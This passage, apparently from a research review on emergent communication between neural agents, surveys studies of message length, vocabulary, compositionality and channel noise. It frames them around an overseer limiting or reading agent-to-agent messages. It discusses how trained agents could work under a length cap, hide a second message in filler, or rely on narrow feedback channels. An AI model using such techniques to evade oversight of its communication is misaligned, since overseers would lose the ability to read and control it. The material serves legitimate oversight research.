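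*On the Correspondence between Compositionality and Imitation in Emergent Neural Communication* (2023) reports that topographic similarity predicted accuracy on new objects in a game similar to that of Chaabouni and colleagues. *Emergent Communication* (2022) reports no such relationship in games with photographs. *Towards Test-Time Adaptation for Emergent Language under Complexity Shifts* (Samiei, Jamalkhah and Soleymani Baghshah, 2026) still describes the link as contested.

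Much of the disagreement may be due to differences in the tests. Agents using an entangled code seem to do well when new situations recombine familiar values, and poorly when a value is nearly new. This is somewhat reassuring for an overseer who worries about agents improvising in strange circumstances, but it doesn't stop agents from coordinating over situations much like those they trained on.

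### What happens in larger networks

Resnick and colleagues' result suggests that larger networks may succeed under a capacity limit at which small ones fail. The evidence is thin because it comes from one design in one game, where enlarging the networks reduced the bits needed by about two. The second design did not reach 22 bits. The possible reduction is also small, since even a perfect learner could only get from 24 bits to 20.

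Nobody appears to have repeated either experiment with networks many times larger or with transformers, the type of network behind language models. Chaabouni and colleagues mention in a footnote that they could not get transformers to play their game successfully. Later work has mostly used small recurrent networks. *Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent Communication* (2025) uses a single recurrent layer for each agent, and the receiver in *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026) is recurrent.

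The closest follow-up is Conklin's doctoral thesis, *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025), whose chapter on the subject first appeared as a 2023 conference paper with Kenny Smith. The agents had to communicate sentences made of a subject, a verb and an object, with 25 options for each. Identifying one of the 15,625 possible sentences takes about 14 bits, and messages of up to six letters can carry about 28 bits. Conklin compared networks of three sizes, with 20 runs for each.

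Larger networks developed less regular codes. Positional disentanglement fell from 0.24 in the smallest networks to 0.08 in the largest, while average entanglement, on Conklin's own scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.54 to 0.80. The larger networks also used more synonyms and more symbols with several meanings. But network size made no significant difference to how well the agents handled a difficult set of new sentences.

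Conklin argues that such codes can still be compositional. English has synonyms, words with several meanings, and forms like "went", which merges an action with a tense, yet people still build new sentences out of them. On this view, the usual measures detect regularity, but a code can be quite irregular while its parts still combine systematically. This would also explain why Resnick and colleagues' 22-bit codes worked for new combinations even though they had to be entangled.

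An outsider has to deal with the irregularity whatever it is called. Conklin's agents had about 14 spare bits, so limited capacity did not force them to use an irregular code. The two experiments suggest that larger networks can manage with a tighter channel and that they make less regular codes even when the channel is wide, both of which make their messages harder to read.

It is uncertain whether this would carry over to transformers. Studies of compositional tasks without signalling have had conflicting results. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), compositional reasoning improved steadily as the networks grew. *COGITAO* (2025), which uses visual puzzles, found no noticeable improvement in handling new combinations as networks grew from 1 million to 25 million parameters.

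### Reading a tightly capped code

An outsider with a log of messages and the objects they described is in much the same position as a new receiver. Chaabouni and colleagues tested how easily new receivers learn an existing code. They took pairs of agents that were at least 80 percent accurate on new objects, froze the sender, and trained a new receiver on its messages.

Compositional codes were much easier to learn. The correlation between positional disentanglement and speed of learning was 0.87 for receivers of the original design, 0.71 for much smaller receivers, and 0.35 for a different type of receiver that read the whole message at once. The new receivers also understood messages about unfamiliar objects better if the code was compositional. With messages of 12 symbols, many of these correlations disappeared.

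The group also examined what each symbol contributed in two codes, both of which were more than 99 percent accurate on new objects with two features. In the more readable code, the receiver could identify the first feature from the last symbol alone in 89 percent of messages, and the second feature from the middle symbol alone in 68 percent. The first symbol resolved the remaining ambiguous cases. In the other code, no single symbol identified either feature more than 8 percent of the time.

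Both codes came from a channel with 100 messages for every object. Relaxing a limit therefore makes a readable code possible but does not ensure that the agents will learn one, and it may make one less likely. On two of the three measures, codes scored lower in larger message spaces, although Chaabouni and colleagues treat this as a flaw in the measures. If the effect is real, a readable code would be most likely in a channel just large enough to hold one.

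Below that size, some entanglement is unavoidable, but the table of codes for the million objects shows that it can be mild. An outsider who knows which bits belong together and can choose which objects to see described needs only ten objects to learn the whole 24-bit code, because ten objects can show every value of every feature. The tidiest 22-bit code takes 100 objects, and the tidiest 20-bit code takes 1,000. If the agents assigned messages to objects at random, the outsider would need to see practically all one million. The capacity limit doesn't force agents to use a random code, and a code that works for unseen combinations can't be completely random. It is unknown how close trained networks come to the tidiest codes.

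Entangled codes are also readable to anyone who has the rule. Writing a six-digit decimal number in binary mixes its digits together, but a pocket calculator can recover them. Whether an outsider can read the agents' code therefore depends heavily on whether it came from a written rule or from training that left no such record.

The task is harder without a log of what the messages described. Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, tried to translate messages about photographs into English without one. Their system learned from a collection of the agents' messages and a separate collection of English captions, with nothing to show which messages matched which captions. The translations scored between 6 and 9 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human wording, while translations of messages from untrained agents scored less than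 0.1. The same system scored slightly under 6 translating Chinese captions.

These translations usually named the main things in a picture but sometimes invented others. On a separate measure of how well a text fits a picture, they scored at most 0.19, compared with 0.29 for the human captions and 0.15 for the untrained agents' messages. Translation was generally worse when the agents used more of their vocabulary and their messages were less predictable. Each training run also produced a different code, so what worked for translating one might not work for the next.

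Levy and colleagues fixed the channel at 36 bits per message, and the messages carried at most about 9 bits of information on average. A tight limit would remove most of that unused capacity. If the million objects are equally likely, the densest 20-bit code uses almost every possible message, each equally often. An outsider who saw only the messages would have no unusual strings or common words to start from, and would need other clues, such as the order of the messages or what the receiver did next.

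Levy and colleagues found that codes with higher scores on the positional measures tended to get worse translations. They suggest that such codes may convey details that captions leave out. A code that is easy for a new receiver to learn may therefore still be hard to translate into English.

An overseer can make a readable code more likely without changing the limit. In *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties*, Kaszyński (2026) trained agents to compare balls that differed in bounciness and friction. The two properties had 25 combinations, and a sender had exactly 25 possible messages, each made of two symbols from a vocabulary of five. Transformers pretrained on images processed the videos, while small networks handled the communication. Each sender needed a code that worked for three receivers at once, and the training procedure reset the receivers at regular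 intervals, so the code also had to be easy to learn from scratch. With this treatment, 54 percent of runs produced a compositional code, compared with 20 percent without it.

The agents only had to report which ball scored higher on each property, so they could do fairly well without telling all 25 combinations apart. The experiment therefore doesn't show that they reached the minimum, but it does suggest that regularly replacing the receivers affects readability more than extra capacity does. Splitting each video among four senders produced compositional codes in all 80 runs, while giving a single sender longer messages did not.

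Elberg and del Rio (2025), in *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations*, also trained successive generations of agents, each of which learned by imitating the previous generation's reconstructions of pictures. The resulting codes were more efficient and more compositional than those of earlier methods. Turnover could therefore both reduce waste and make messages easier to read. However, for the million objects with six features, giving each feature its own bits would still require a channel of at least 24 bits.

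## Message length and vocabulary when there is room to spare

An overseer who wants to set a bandwidth limit will probably start by measuring how much the agents send. This measurement is a good guide only if the agents don't send more than they need to. The networks in the two 2020 experiments had two or three spare bits when they began to succeed, and agents in other games have had more than a hundred spare bits.

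### Long messages for common inputs

People tend to shorten the words they use most, which linguists call Zipf's law of abbreviation. *Direct and indirect evidence of compression of word lengths* (Petrini, Casas-i-Muñoz et al., 2023) found this pattern in speech in 46 languages from 14 families. This pattern makes a language efficient in the same way as Shannon's code for four letters, which gave the most common letter the shortest string.

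*Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2019) tested whether neural networks do the same. The sender saw one of 1,000 inputs, and the receiver had to identify it from the sender's message. The most common input appeared 13 percent of the time, the second most common half as often, the third a third as often, and so on, much like words in a language. Messages could have up to 30 symbols, including a final end marker. With a vocabulary of 40, a message could carry over 140 more bits than were needed to identify the input.

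The most efficient code gives the shortest messages to the most common inputs. If the vocabulary has V symbols, including the end marker, there are (V − 1)^(n − 1) messages of length n. With five symbols, there is one message of length 1 (the end marker alone), four of length 2, 16 of length 3, and so on. The most common input gets the message of length 1, the next four get the messages of length 2, and the rarest inputs need six symbols. The table gives the average message length, weighted by how often each input occurs. For comparison, it includes a code made by choosing symbols at random until the end marker comes up.

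| Vocabulary | Optimal code | Random typing | Trained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.55 | 7.56 | 26.98 |
| 10 | 2.82 | 11.27 | 26.73 |
| 40 | 2.29 | 21.30 | 29.40 |
| 1,000 | 1.86 | 29.67 | 29.98 |

The agents' messages were almost as long as the channel allowed. They were about 8 times longer than necessary with a vocabulary of five symbols, and 13 times longer with 40. With 1,000 symbols, practically every message had the maximum length. The agents also reversed Zipf's law by giving the longest messages to the most common inputs. With vocabularies of up to 40 symbols, assigning the same messages to the inputs at random would have made messages significantly shorter on average. According to Chaabouni and colleagues, a large survey of human and animal communication had found no system that was inefficient in this way.

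This is consistent with Kharitonov and colleagues' finding that a sender passes on little more information than the receiver lacks, because a long message doesn't have to carry more information than a short one. They measured information rather than length, and their messages had only one symbol. Agents seem to limit how much information they send even without an incentive to do so, but they don't seem to limit how many symbols they use.

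### Where the long messages come from

Before training, the sender chooses symbols at random. With a vocabulary of five, it picks the end marker one time in five, so its messages average about 5 symbols. Training raises the average to 27.

Chaabouni and colleagues therefore looked at the receiver. They fed messages from several codes to 50 untrained receivers and measured how far apart the resulting internal states were. The further apart two states are, the easier it should be for a receiver to learn to distinguish them. The trained agents' long messages produced the most widely spaced states, ahead of both the optimal code and words from human languages. Training doesn't penalize the sender for extra symbols, so nothing counteracts this advantage. People behave similarly in experiments where long messages take no extra effort.

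A second explanation, from *Lewis's Signaling Game as beta-VAE For Natural Word Lengths and Segments* (Ueda and Taniguchi, 2023), is that most of the messages a channel allows are long. With 40 symbols, there are 39 times as many messages of length 30 as of length 29, and about 97 percent of all possible messages have the maximum length. The usual training objective rewards only correct guesses, so it treats all messages as equally good. Researchers also tend to reward the sender for variety, to keep it exploring, and most of the variety is among the long messages.

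### Charging for length

Chaabouni and colleagues then made the sender pay for each symbol. Training normally minimises the receiver's error, −ln p, where p is the probability that the receiver gives to the correct input. They added a length penalty:

loss = −ln p + α × |m|,

where |m| is the number of symbols in the message and α is the charge per symbol. With α = 0.5, an extra symbol pays for itself only if it multiplies p by at least e^0.5, or about 1.65.

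With 40 symbols, this penalty reduced the average message length from 29.40 to 7.22 and made messages for common inputs shorter than those for rare ones. Messages were still three times as long as in the optimal code and about twice as long as English words, which average 3.68 letters when the 1,000 most common are weighted by frequency. The agents also learned more slowly, and fewer runs succeeded. Higher penalties reduced the number of successful runs further. In a game with 1,000 symbols, α = 1 brought the messages close to the optimal code, but with larger values of α the agents never learned to communicate.

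The penalty on each symbol was probably not high enough to make silence the better choice, as it is in Skyrms's example. With 1,000 symbols, the optimal code uses 0.86 more symbols on average than always sending only the end marker, but it removes all of the receiver's uncertainty, which reduces the loss by about 5.2. The code therefore lowers the total loss at any penalty below about 6 per symbol. Unless the group tried penalties that high, the agents failed because the penalty made a good code hard to find.

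Ueda and Taniguchi's reasoning implies that a length penalty α outweighs the greater number of possible long messages only if it exceeds ln(V − 1), which is about 3.7 for a vocabulary of 40 symbols. But a penalty of 0.5 shortened the messages considerably, so their explanation is unlikely to be the main one. They present it as an addition to the earlier account.

Their own method penalizes surprise instead of length. The receiver also learns to predict each symbol from the ones before it, and the sender loses reward for symbols the receiver did not expect. In games with 4,096 objects, this produced codes with higher topographic similarity than either the usual objective or a length penalty. The messages also divided into more segments when the objects had more features, as one would expect if the segments worked like words. However, the segments matched the objects' features less well than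 single symbols did. The choice of penalty may therefore affect how readable the code is as well as how long the messages are.

### A lazy sender and an impatient receiver

In *LazImpa*, Rita, Chaabouni and Dupoux (2020) got much shorter messages from the same game, with a vocabulary of 40 and a maximum length of 30. They first examined the usual long messages by replacing one symbol at a time with a random one and checking whether the receiver's answer changed. On average, only 3.33 symbols per message affected the answer, and they were at the very end. Taken on their own, these symbols even followed Zipf's law and were close to the optimal code.

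The rest of the message may still contain some information, even though it looks like filler. If a message contains the same information twice, changing one copy has no effect, so the test counts neither copy as informative. Chaabouni and colleagues had found that agents often repeat a symbol many times in a row.

Rita and colleagues changed both agents. Their impatient receiver guesses after every symbol, and training minimises the average error of all its guesses, so it pays to put the information early in the message. Their lazy sender pays a charge per symbol that depends on how well the agents are already doing:

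α = accuracy^45 / 10.

The penalty on each symbol rises with accuracy, from less than 0.001 at 90 percent to 0.064 at 99 percent, and it can never exceed 0.1. The agents can therefore use as many symbols as they like while they look for a code that works, and they have to shorten their messages only afterwards. This matters because standard agents started to succeed only once their messages were longer than about 25 symbols.

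| Code | Average length, all inputs equal | Average length, weighted by frequency | Informative symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard agents | 29.6 | 29.91 | 3.33 |
| Lazy sender, impatient receiver | 5.49 | 3.78 | 2.67 |
| Four human languages | 5.46 | 3.55 | – |
| Optimal code | 2.96 | 2.29 | 1.96 |

All six runs succeeded, and the agents' messages were about as short as human words. Their weighted average length was roughly half what Chaabouni and colleagues got with a fixed penalty, even though the maximum penalty was only a fifth as large. The networks in the two experiments differed in size, but the comparison suggests that the timing of the penalty and the type of receiver matter more than how large the penalty is.

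Neither change was enough by itself. With a lazy sender and a standard receiver, messages stayed close to the maximum length. All the information was at the end of each message, so shortening the messages made the agents less accurate, and the length penalty then fell to almost nothing. With an impatient receiver and no length penalty, messages settled at around 20 symbols, and the most common inputs got the shortest ones. This is better evidence that the receiver causes the long messages than the test on untrained receivers, because here changing the receiver shortened them.

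The maximum message length affected the final code even though the average message was far shorter than the maximum. When Rita and colleagues lowered the maximum from 30 to 20, the weighted average length fell from 3.78 to 3.12, presumably because the agents began with long messages and the lower maximum left them less to shorten. A smaller vocabulary made the agents less efficient. With a vocabulary of ten, they averaged 6.54 symbols per message, 2.3 times the optimum, compared with 1.7 times the optimum with a vocabulary of 40.

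Researchers still have to add such pressures deliberately. *Factors Influencing the Emergence of Dependency Length Minimization in Neural Agent Simulations* (2026) notes that the need to communicate may not produce an efficient code unless agents also face a pressure such as least effort, impatience or noise. In *The emergence of numerical representations in communicating artificial agents* (2026), agents learned to communicate how many dots they saw, and the paper suggests that penalties for producing and perceiving messages could shorten their codes.

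### How many symbols agents use

Agents that always use the maximum length may still leave much of their vocabulary unused. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026) varied the vocabulary from 2 to 500 symbols in a population of ten agents. In each round, two agents saw the same ten celebrity photographs, and one had to identify the target photograph to the other with a single symbol. The researchers counted how many different symbols made up 95 percent of the messages.

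In the group's own model, every agent both sent and received, and receivers learned to imitate the sender's choice of symbol. With two symbols, the agents succeeded in 19.84 percent of rounds, which is about the best possible, since two symbols can pick out at most two of ten photographs. With ten symbols, they succeeded 76 percent of the time, although ten would be enough for agents with a rule for ordering any ten photographs. With 35 or more, they succeeded more than 96 percent of the time and settled on 31 to 35 symbols, even when they had 500 to choose from.

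For comparison, the group trained a population of five agents that only sent and five that only received, as in most signalling games. These agents used 30 symbols when 35 were available and 64 when 500 were available, and they succeeded less often. Part of the increase came from senders developing separate codes. With 500 symbols available, two senders describing the same target chose the same symbol only 6 percent of the time. The receivers learned each sender's code separately, and an outsider would have to do the same.

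The first population kept to a small vocabulary largely because imitation put its agents under pressure to agree with each other. When agents switched roles but did not imitate each other, they used 77 out of 100 symbols, compared with 36 for those that did. They also succeeded slightly more often, 98.6 percent of the time instead of 97.4. Imitation also made the code easier to learn. In a game with colours, a newcomer needed about 10,000 rounds to learn a code that had developed without imitation, but fewer than 5,000 if the agents had imitated each other strongly.

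Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni (2021), in *Interpretable agent communication from scratch*, found that a single sender and receiver also stopped adding symbols, but much later. The sender saw a photograph and sent one symbol, and the receiver had to find the photograph among 128. The training photographs came from 1,000 categories.

| Symbols available | Symbols used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 512 | 68.8% |
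| 1,024 | 1,023 | 76.3% |
| 2,048 | 2,042 | 81.5% |
| 3,072 | 2,573 | 81.5% |
| 4,096 | 2,461 | 77.7% |

The sender saw only the target photograph, not the 127 others it had to be distinguished from, so a more precise description made confusion less likely. This gave the agents a reason to use more than 128 symbols, even though seven bits would have been enough to pick out the target if the sender had seen all 128 photographs. Dessì and colleagues suggest that about 2,500 is the natural number of symbols for describing this collection.

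The number of symbols agents use may depend on the training method as much as on the photographs. *VQEL* (2025) compared three training methods with vocabularies of up to 100 symbols. Under two standard methods, agents left a growing share of the vocabulary unused as it got larger. Under the paper's own method, they used every symbol at every size and were more accurate. An overseer therefore shouldn't assume that agents have no use for the symbols they leave unused.

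In other cases, agents use the extra room but gain little from it. In *The Grammar of Emergent Languages*, van der Wal, de Boer and colleagues (2020) varied the maximum message length from 3 to 10 symbols and the vocabulary from 6 to 27 symbols. The receiver had to pick the right picture out of four, and agents succeeded at least 95 percent of the time in every setting. They described 40,000 pictures with about 170 different messages in the smallest message space and about 10,000 in the largest, where they typically used the full length and the whole vocabulary. Messages of up to five symbols had no interesting grammatical structure. Messages of ten symbols were more structured than random strings but much less structured than simple human sentences.

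### Small vocabularies and readable codes

The idea that a tight vocabulary leads to a readable code goes back at least to *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017). One agent saw an object with a colour, a style and a shape, each with four possible values, making 64 objects in all. The other had to find out two of the three features by asking two questions. Each question and each reply was a single symbol. The researchers trained the agents on 80 percent of the objects and tested them on the rest.

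| Possible questions | Possible answers | Both features right, new objects |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4, and the answering agent has no memory | 74.4% |

All three pairs of agents got every training object right. With 64 possible answers, the answering agent mostly ignored the questions and gave each object its own pairs of symbols, so it had no agreed code for new objects. With 12, it had one symbol for each feature value, enough for a compositional code, but the agents learned an entangled one in which the second answer had no meaning without the first. Each answer had a fixed meaning for each question only in the third setting.

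The smallest vocabulary prevented the agents from giving each of the 64 objects its own message. Two answers from a vocabulary of four symbols allow only 16 messages, which is just enough to describe two features with four values each. However, Kottur and colleagues removed the answering agent's memory at the same time, because memory let it use the same symbol differently in the first and second rounds. We therefore can't tell from their experiment how much of the improvement came from the vocabulary.

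The small number of objects may also partly explain the poor results with larger vocabularies. It was a handicap in the 2020 experiment by Chaabouni's group too.

### A cap and a price

Penalising message length is closely related to limiting average length. *Self-Compression of Chain-of-Thought via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains language models to reason more briefly, shows that its penalty has the same effect as maximising accuracy under a weighted length constraint. Under a limit on the average, agents can use long messages for rare situations only if they use short messages for common ones. A cap on each message gives them no reason to shorten messages already within it, and agents in the 1,000-input game sent messages close to the 30-symbol limit.

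Measuring agents' traffic can therefore be misleading. Suppose an overseer sees standard agents using 30 symbols per message and decides a cap of ten would stop them. It would stop those agents, at least until they retrained, because everything the receiver needs comes in the last few symbols. But agents trained with a lazy sender and an impatient receiver could do the same task under that cap with little or no loss, because their messages average 5.49 symbols and the informative symbols come first.

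Agents usually fail to find a code if they have almost no spare capacity or if using the channel carries a high penalty from the start. Introducing the penalty later avoids both problems, because agents first find a code with plenty of room and then compress it. They might never have found the resulting code if they had trained under a tight cap.

Agents will probably keep using a compressed code even after the pressure to compress is gone. Samiei and colleagues point out that pressures during training fix how complex an agent's messages can be, and that agents can't change this later. The agents therefore can't switch to longer messages when a new situation calls for finer distinctions.

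A penalty on each symbol doesn't limit how much information the symbol carries. In the 1,000-input game, the optimal length falls from 3.55 symbols to 1.86 as the vocabulary grows from 5 to 1,000, so agents penalised per symbol benefit from a larger vocabulary. To limit information, a designer would have to penalise each bit, as Kapoor and colleagues did. A length penalty does have the advantage of removing most of the filler, where agents could otherwise hide a second message.

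Developers of language-model agents already have a reason to penalize long messages, because they pay for every token, the word or piece of a word that a model reads or writes. *What Should Agents Say?* (2026) describes a rule for what agents should put in their messages to each other, which reduced token use by 38.7 percent on average while the agents did their tasks as well as before or better. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, compares shorter protocols of this kind to the jargon of human experts. One method it covers, Optima, trains agents to do well on the task, use few tokens and keep their messages readable. A developer who left out readability would save just as much money, but would also be training agents to fit more into any limit an overseer later set on message length.

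## Noise in the channel

An overseer can also reduce a channel's capacity by corrupting some of the symbols in transit. This noise may change which code the agents learn. Kuciński, Kołodziej and colleagues (2021), in *Catalytic Role Of Noise And Necessity Of Inductive Biases*, proved that under certain conditions the best codes for a noisy channel are exactly the compositional ones. If trained agents learn such codes, noise could both limit capacity and make messages easier for an overseer to read.

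### What noise costs

Suppose the vocabulary has q symbols, and the channel replaces each symbol with probability ε by one of the other q − 1, all equally likely. This is called a symmetric channel. The receiver is uncertain about two things. It doesn't know whether a symbol is the original, which costs H(ε) = −ε log2 ε − (1 − ε) log2(1 − ε) bits. If the symbol is a replacement, which happens in a fraction ε of cases, it also doesn't know which of the other q − 1 symbols the sender chose. Subtracting both from the noiseless capacity gives

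C = log2 q − H(ε) − ε log2(q − 1) bits per symbol.

With five symbols and ε = 0.1, the capacity is 2.32 − 0.47 − 0.20 = 1.65 bits per symbol. Two symbols therefore carry 3.3 bits, compared with 4.6 without noise. Naming one of 16 equally likely objects takes 4 bits, so this much noise makes a two-symbol message too short for the task.

The channel is too small here only in the sense that it is unreliable, since both symbols still arrive intact 81 percent of the time. Agents that can send more symbols can make errors as rare as they like. If they encode many objects together in long blocks, they need only about 1.4 times as many symbols as on a clean channel (2.32 ÷ 1.65). Noise therefore acts as a bandwidth limit only if something else limits how many symbols the agents send.

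### Why noise can favour compositional codes

The four objects are again red or blue and a circle or a square. In the compositional code, the messages for red circle, red square, blue circle and blue square are aa, ab, ba and bb. The entangled code swaps the last two, so blue circle is bb and blue square is ba. The table shows how many features the receiver gets wrong when the channel corrupts a message.

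| Corrupted symbols | Wrong features, compositional code | Wrong features, entangled code |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 1 | 2 |
| Second only | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1 |

For example, if aa turns into ba, a receiver using the compositional code reads "blue circle" and gets only the color wrong. With the entangled code, it reads "blue square" and gets both features wrong. The entangled code does better when both symbols change, but that is rare. At ε = 0.1, the compositional code averages 0.20 wrong features per message and the entangled code 0.28. The compositional code averages fewer errors whenever ε is below one half.

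This advantage depends on agents getting partial credit. They identify the whole object 81 percent of the time with either code, so agents that score only for a perfect answer have no reason to prefer one over the other.

The theorem generalises the example. Let f be the object's features, f′ the features the receiver decodes, and ρ(f′, f) the number it gets wrong. The agents try to minimise

J = E[G(ρ(f′, f))],

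the average of a penalty G that increases with every additional mistake. If ε is greater than zero and less than (q − 1)/q, a one-to-one code minimises J if and only if it is compositional.

Below the threshold, the channel is more likely to turn a message into one that differs in few symbols than into one that differs in many. The best code therefore gives similar messages to objects that differ in few features, so that the most likely errors are also the least serious. The proof shows that if a code breaks this rule anywhere, swapping two of its messages lowers the penalty. Only a compositional code follows the rule for every object.

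At the threshold, every symbol is equally likely to arrive whatever the sender chose, so the capacity is zero. With five symbols the threshold is ε = 0.8, and the theorem covers every noise level up to it.

It needs several assumptions:

- The sender sees the features themselves, not a picture.
- All features have the same number of values, messages have one symbol per feature, and the vocabulary has one symbol per value.
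- Every object has its own message, and the receiver knows the code perfectly.
- The channel corrupts each symbol independently and has no favourite replacements.
- The agents get partial credit.

The second assumption leaves no spare capacity. With spare capacity, agents could choose messages that differ enough for the receiver to recognise and correct a corrupted one. Kuciński and colleagues acknowledge that noise might then favour error-correcting codes that are not compositional. The theorem also concerns only the best code, which training may not find.

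### Four shapes in four colours

Their experiment relaxed several of these assumptions. The sender saw a picture of one of four shapes in one of four colours and sent two symbols from a vocabulary of five, which allows 25 messages for 16 objects. The receiver named the shape and the colour separately. At each noise level, the group trained 100 pairs of networks from different random starting points.

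Topographic similarity averaged 0.79 without noise, rose to 0.87 at ε = 0.1, then fell to 0.80 at ε = 0.2 and 0.74 at ε = 0.3. Accuracy fell from 97 percent without noise to 89 percent at ε = 0.1 and 59 percent at ε = 0.3. On a second set of pictures, topographic similarity rose more, from 0.71 to 0.86.

These codes were already quite compositional without noise, since a random one-to-one code would score below 0.2. The receiver's separate outputs for shape and colour probably explain much of this. Kuciński and colleagues call these separate outputs the strongest influence towards compositionality that they studied.

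The group then varied the number of messages and features. For each variant, the table compares agents trained without noise to agents trained at the noise level that gave the highest topographic similarity.

| Objects | Possible messages | Best noise level | Topographic similarity, no noise → best | Accuracy, no noise → best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (two features) | 16 | 0.06 | 0.74 → 0.76 | 71% → 65% |
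| 16 (two features) | 25 | 0.10 | 0.79 → 0.87 | 97% → 89% |
| 16 (two features) | 64 | 0.24 | 0.79 → 0.88 | 98% → 93% |
| 64 (three features) | 125 | 0.08 | 0.76 → 0.80 | 89% → 81% |
| 256 (four features) | 625 | 0.02 | 0.68 → 0.74 | 71% → 83% |

Noise made no clear difference when the channel had 16 messages for 16 objects, even though this setting matches the theorem's second assumption exactly. The agents performed poorly even without noise, as networks with no spare capacity usually do. The theorem identifies the best code for such a channel, but these networks often failed to learn any complete code.

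Noise helped more with 64 messages. Accuracy stayed at 98 percent up to ε = 0.14, and topographic similarity peaked at a much higher noise level. Small amounts of noise, however, lowered topographic similarity to about 0.74. With both 25 and 64 messages, topographic similarity peaked at the noise level where two symbols can carry slightly more than 3 bits. This may be a coincidence, because both peaks are broad.

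Delaying the noise also helped. When the group introduced it at ε = 0.15 after 2,700 of the 200,000 training updates, topographic similarity reached 0.90 and accuracy reached 91 percent. When they waited only 200 updates, both figures were about 5 points lower. Length penalties also worked better once agents had found a code.

In the main experiment, noise altered the sender's probabilities before the sender picked a symbol. In a variant, noise scrambled symbols after the sender had picked them, as a real channel would. Topographic similarity in the variant reached 0.80 at best, barely above the 0.79 without noise, and dropped to 0.63 at a noise setting of only 0.015. The benefit of noise may therefore depend on details of the training method.

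Kuciński and colleagues don't state whether the noise was on when they measured accuracy, but their results imply that it was off. At ε = 0.16, 47 of the 100 pairs were more than 90 percent accurate. With the noise on at this level, no code for 16 objects and 25 messages could identify more than 72 percent of objects completely, or get more than 86 percent of individual features right. Accuracy must therefore have fallen because noisy training produced worse codes, and the agents would have done even worse over the noisy channel. With the noise on at ε = 0.1, the best possible code identifies 82 percent of objects.

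### Readable in whose terms?

Noise favours codes that are compositional in the features the agents are rewarded for getting right, which may not be the ones a person would pick. In the entangled code for four objects, the first symbol gives the colour, and the second is "a" for red circles and blue squares and "b" for red squares and blue circles. Someone who regarded that second grouping as a basic feature would call the code compositional. Kuciński and colleagues show that if all combinations of features are equally common, nothing in the data favours one set of features over another, so the preference has to come from the networks or from how training scores them.

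They tested this by shuffling the 16 combinations of shape and colour, giving each a new pair of arbitrary labels, and scoring the receiver on those labels. Noise had its largest effect in this test, raising topographic similarity, measured against the new labels, from 0.59 without noise to 0.87 at ε = 0.12. An outsider looking for shapes and colours would have found these codes entangled. Noise may therefore help an overseer who knows what the agents' reward depends on much more than one who is trying to find out.

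Compositional codes also did not extend automatically to new objects. The group withheld some combinations of shape and colour from training at ε = 0.1, and the sender's messages for them did not follow the pattern it used for the others. They mostly followed it after about 50 more training updates that included those combinations.

### Saying more than necessary

People cope with noise partly by being redundant, so a listener who misses a word can still follow. *Implicit Repair with Reinforcement Learning in Emergent Communication* tested whether agents do the same. The sender described a photograph with ten symbols from a vocabulary of 20, and the channel blanked out each symbol with a fixed probability λ. A blank does less damage than a wrong symbol because the receiver knows which part is missing. This is called an erasure channel, and its capacity is (1 − λ) log2 q bits per symbol, where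 q is the vocabulary size. Even when λ is 0.5, a ten-symbol message can carry about 21.6 bits, which is enough in principle to identify any of the roughly one million photographs in the collection.

The receiver had to find the right photograph among 4,096. Agents trained on a clean channel succeeded 97 percent of the time on that channel, but only 6 percent when the channel blanked out half the symbols. Agents trained with this noise succeeded 68 percent of the time under the same conditions and still reached 97 percent on a clean channel. Training with noise preserved accuracy on a clean channel only when the agents trained with many candidates. With 16 candidates per training round, it lowered that accuracy from 39 to 27 percent.

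The paper concludes that the agents learned to send redundant messages. Klamra, Keur and Alhama (2025), in *Noise May Drown Out Words but Foster Compositionality*, measured redundancy directly and mostly did not find it. Their senders used up to five symbols from a vocabulary of ten, and the receiver chose among five objects. One channel blanked out symbols. Another deleted them without a trace, so the receiver couldn't tell where the gap was. Klamra and colleagues compared the entropy H(M) of the messages with the highest entropy possible for messages of that length:

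redundancy = 1 − H(M)/Hmax(M).

By this measure, agents' messages usually became less redundant as noise increased, or stayed the same. Removing a small penalty on length made little difference. Topographic similarity, however, increased in some settings. When the sender saw a list of an object's attributes, moderate blanking raised it but deletion had almost no effect. When the sender saw a picture, deletion raised it and the effect of blanking was unclear. Klamra and colleagues suggest that compositionality, or some other property, may explain the robustness that the earlier paper attributed to redundancy.

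This is plausible for their own game. If the sender means "red hat" and only "red" arrives, the receiver can often still choose correctly among five objects. It is less convincing for a choice among 4,096 photographs. Agents trained with noise still succeeded about 75 percent of the time when five of the ten symbols were missing. That figure is an average over ten different choices of which five to hide. Since half a message was usually enough for the task, the rest was largely redundant.

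The entropy measure can also miss redundancy. Klamra's senders chose symbols partly at random, so a sender with several interchangeable messages for one object has a high H(M) and looks less redundant, even though the choice between those messages gives the receiver no information about the object. Messages in the photograph game could also carry much more information, at 43 bits each on a clean channel compared with at most about 17.

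### Saying it again

Agents can also repeat a message after something goes wrong, but this requires some form of feedback. Klamra and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Nikolaus in which noise made codes more compositional, except when the receiver could ask for a repair. The receiver's feedback was a single bit after each symbol, according to *Implicit Repair with Reinforcement Learning in Emergent Communication*. Agents that can ask for repairs are apparently under less pressure to develop a code that withstands noise. An overseer who adds noise to make messages readable would therefore have to watch for feedback channels, even very narrow ones.

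Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, gave the feedback to the sender instead. Two agents each had a private state with three possible values, and each had to act on both states for ten steps. At every step, an agent could send one of six symbols, for a small penalty, or stay silent. Each agent also received an echo of its own last message, with noise substituting a random symbol a quarter of the time.

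All ten pairs learned to speak more often after a corrupted echo. The average increase was 12 percentage points, but the smallest was 1 point, and only three pairs regularly corrected themselves. In a separate test on an otherwise clean channel, Wu and Xiao forced an error at different steps.

| Step of the error | Increase in the chance of speaking next | Gain in the receiver's accuracy from the next message |
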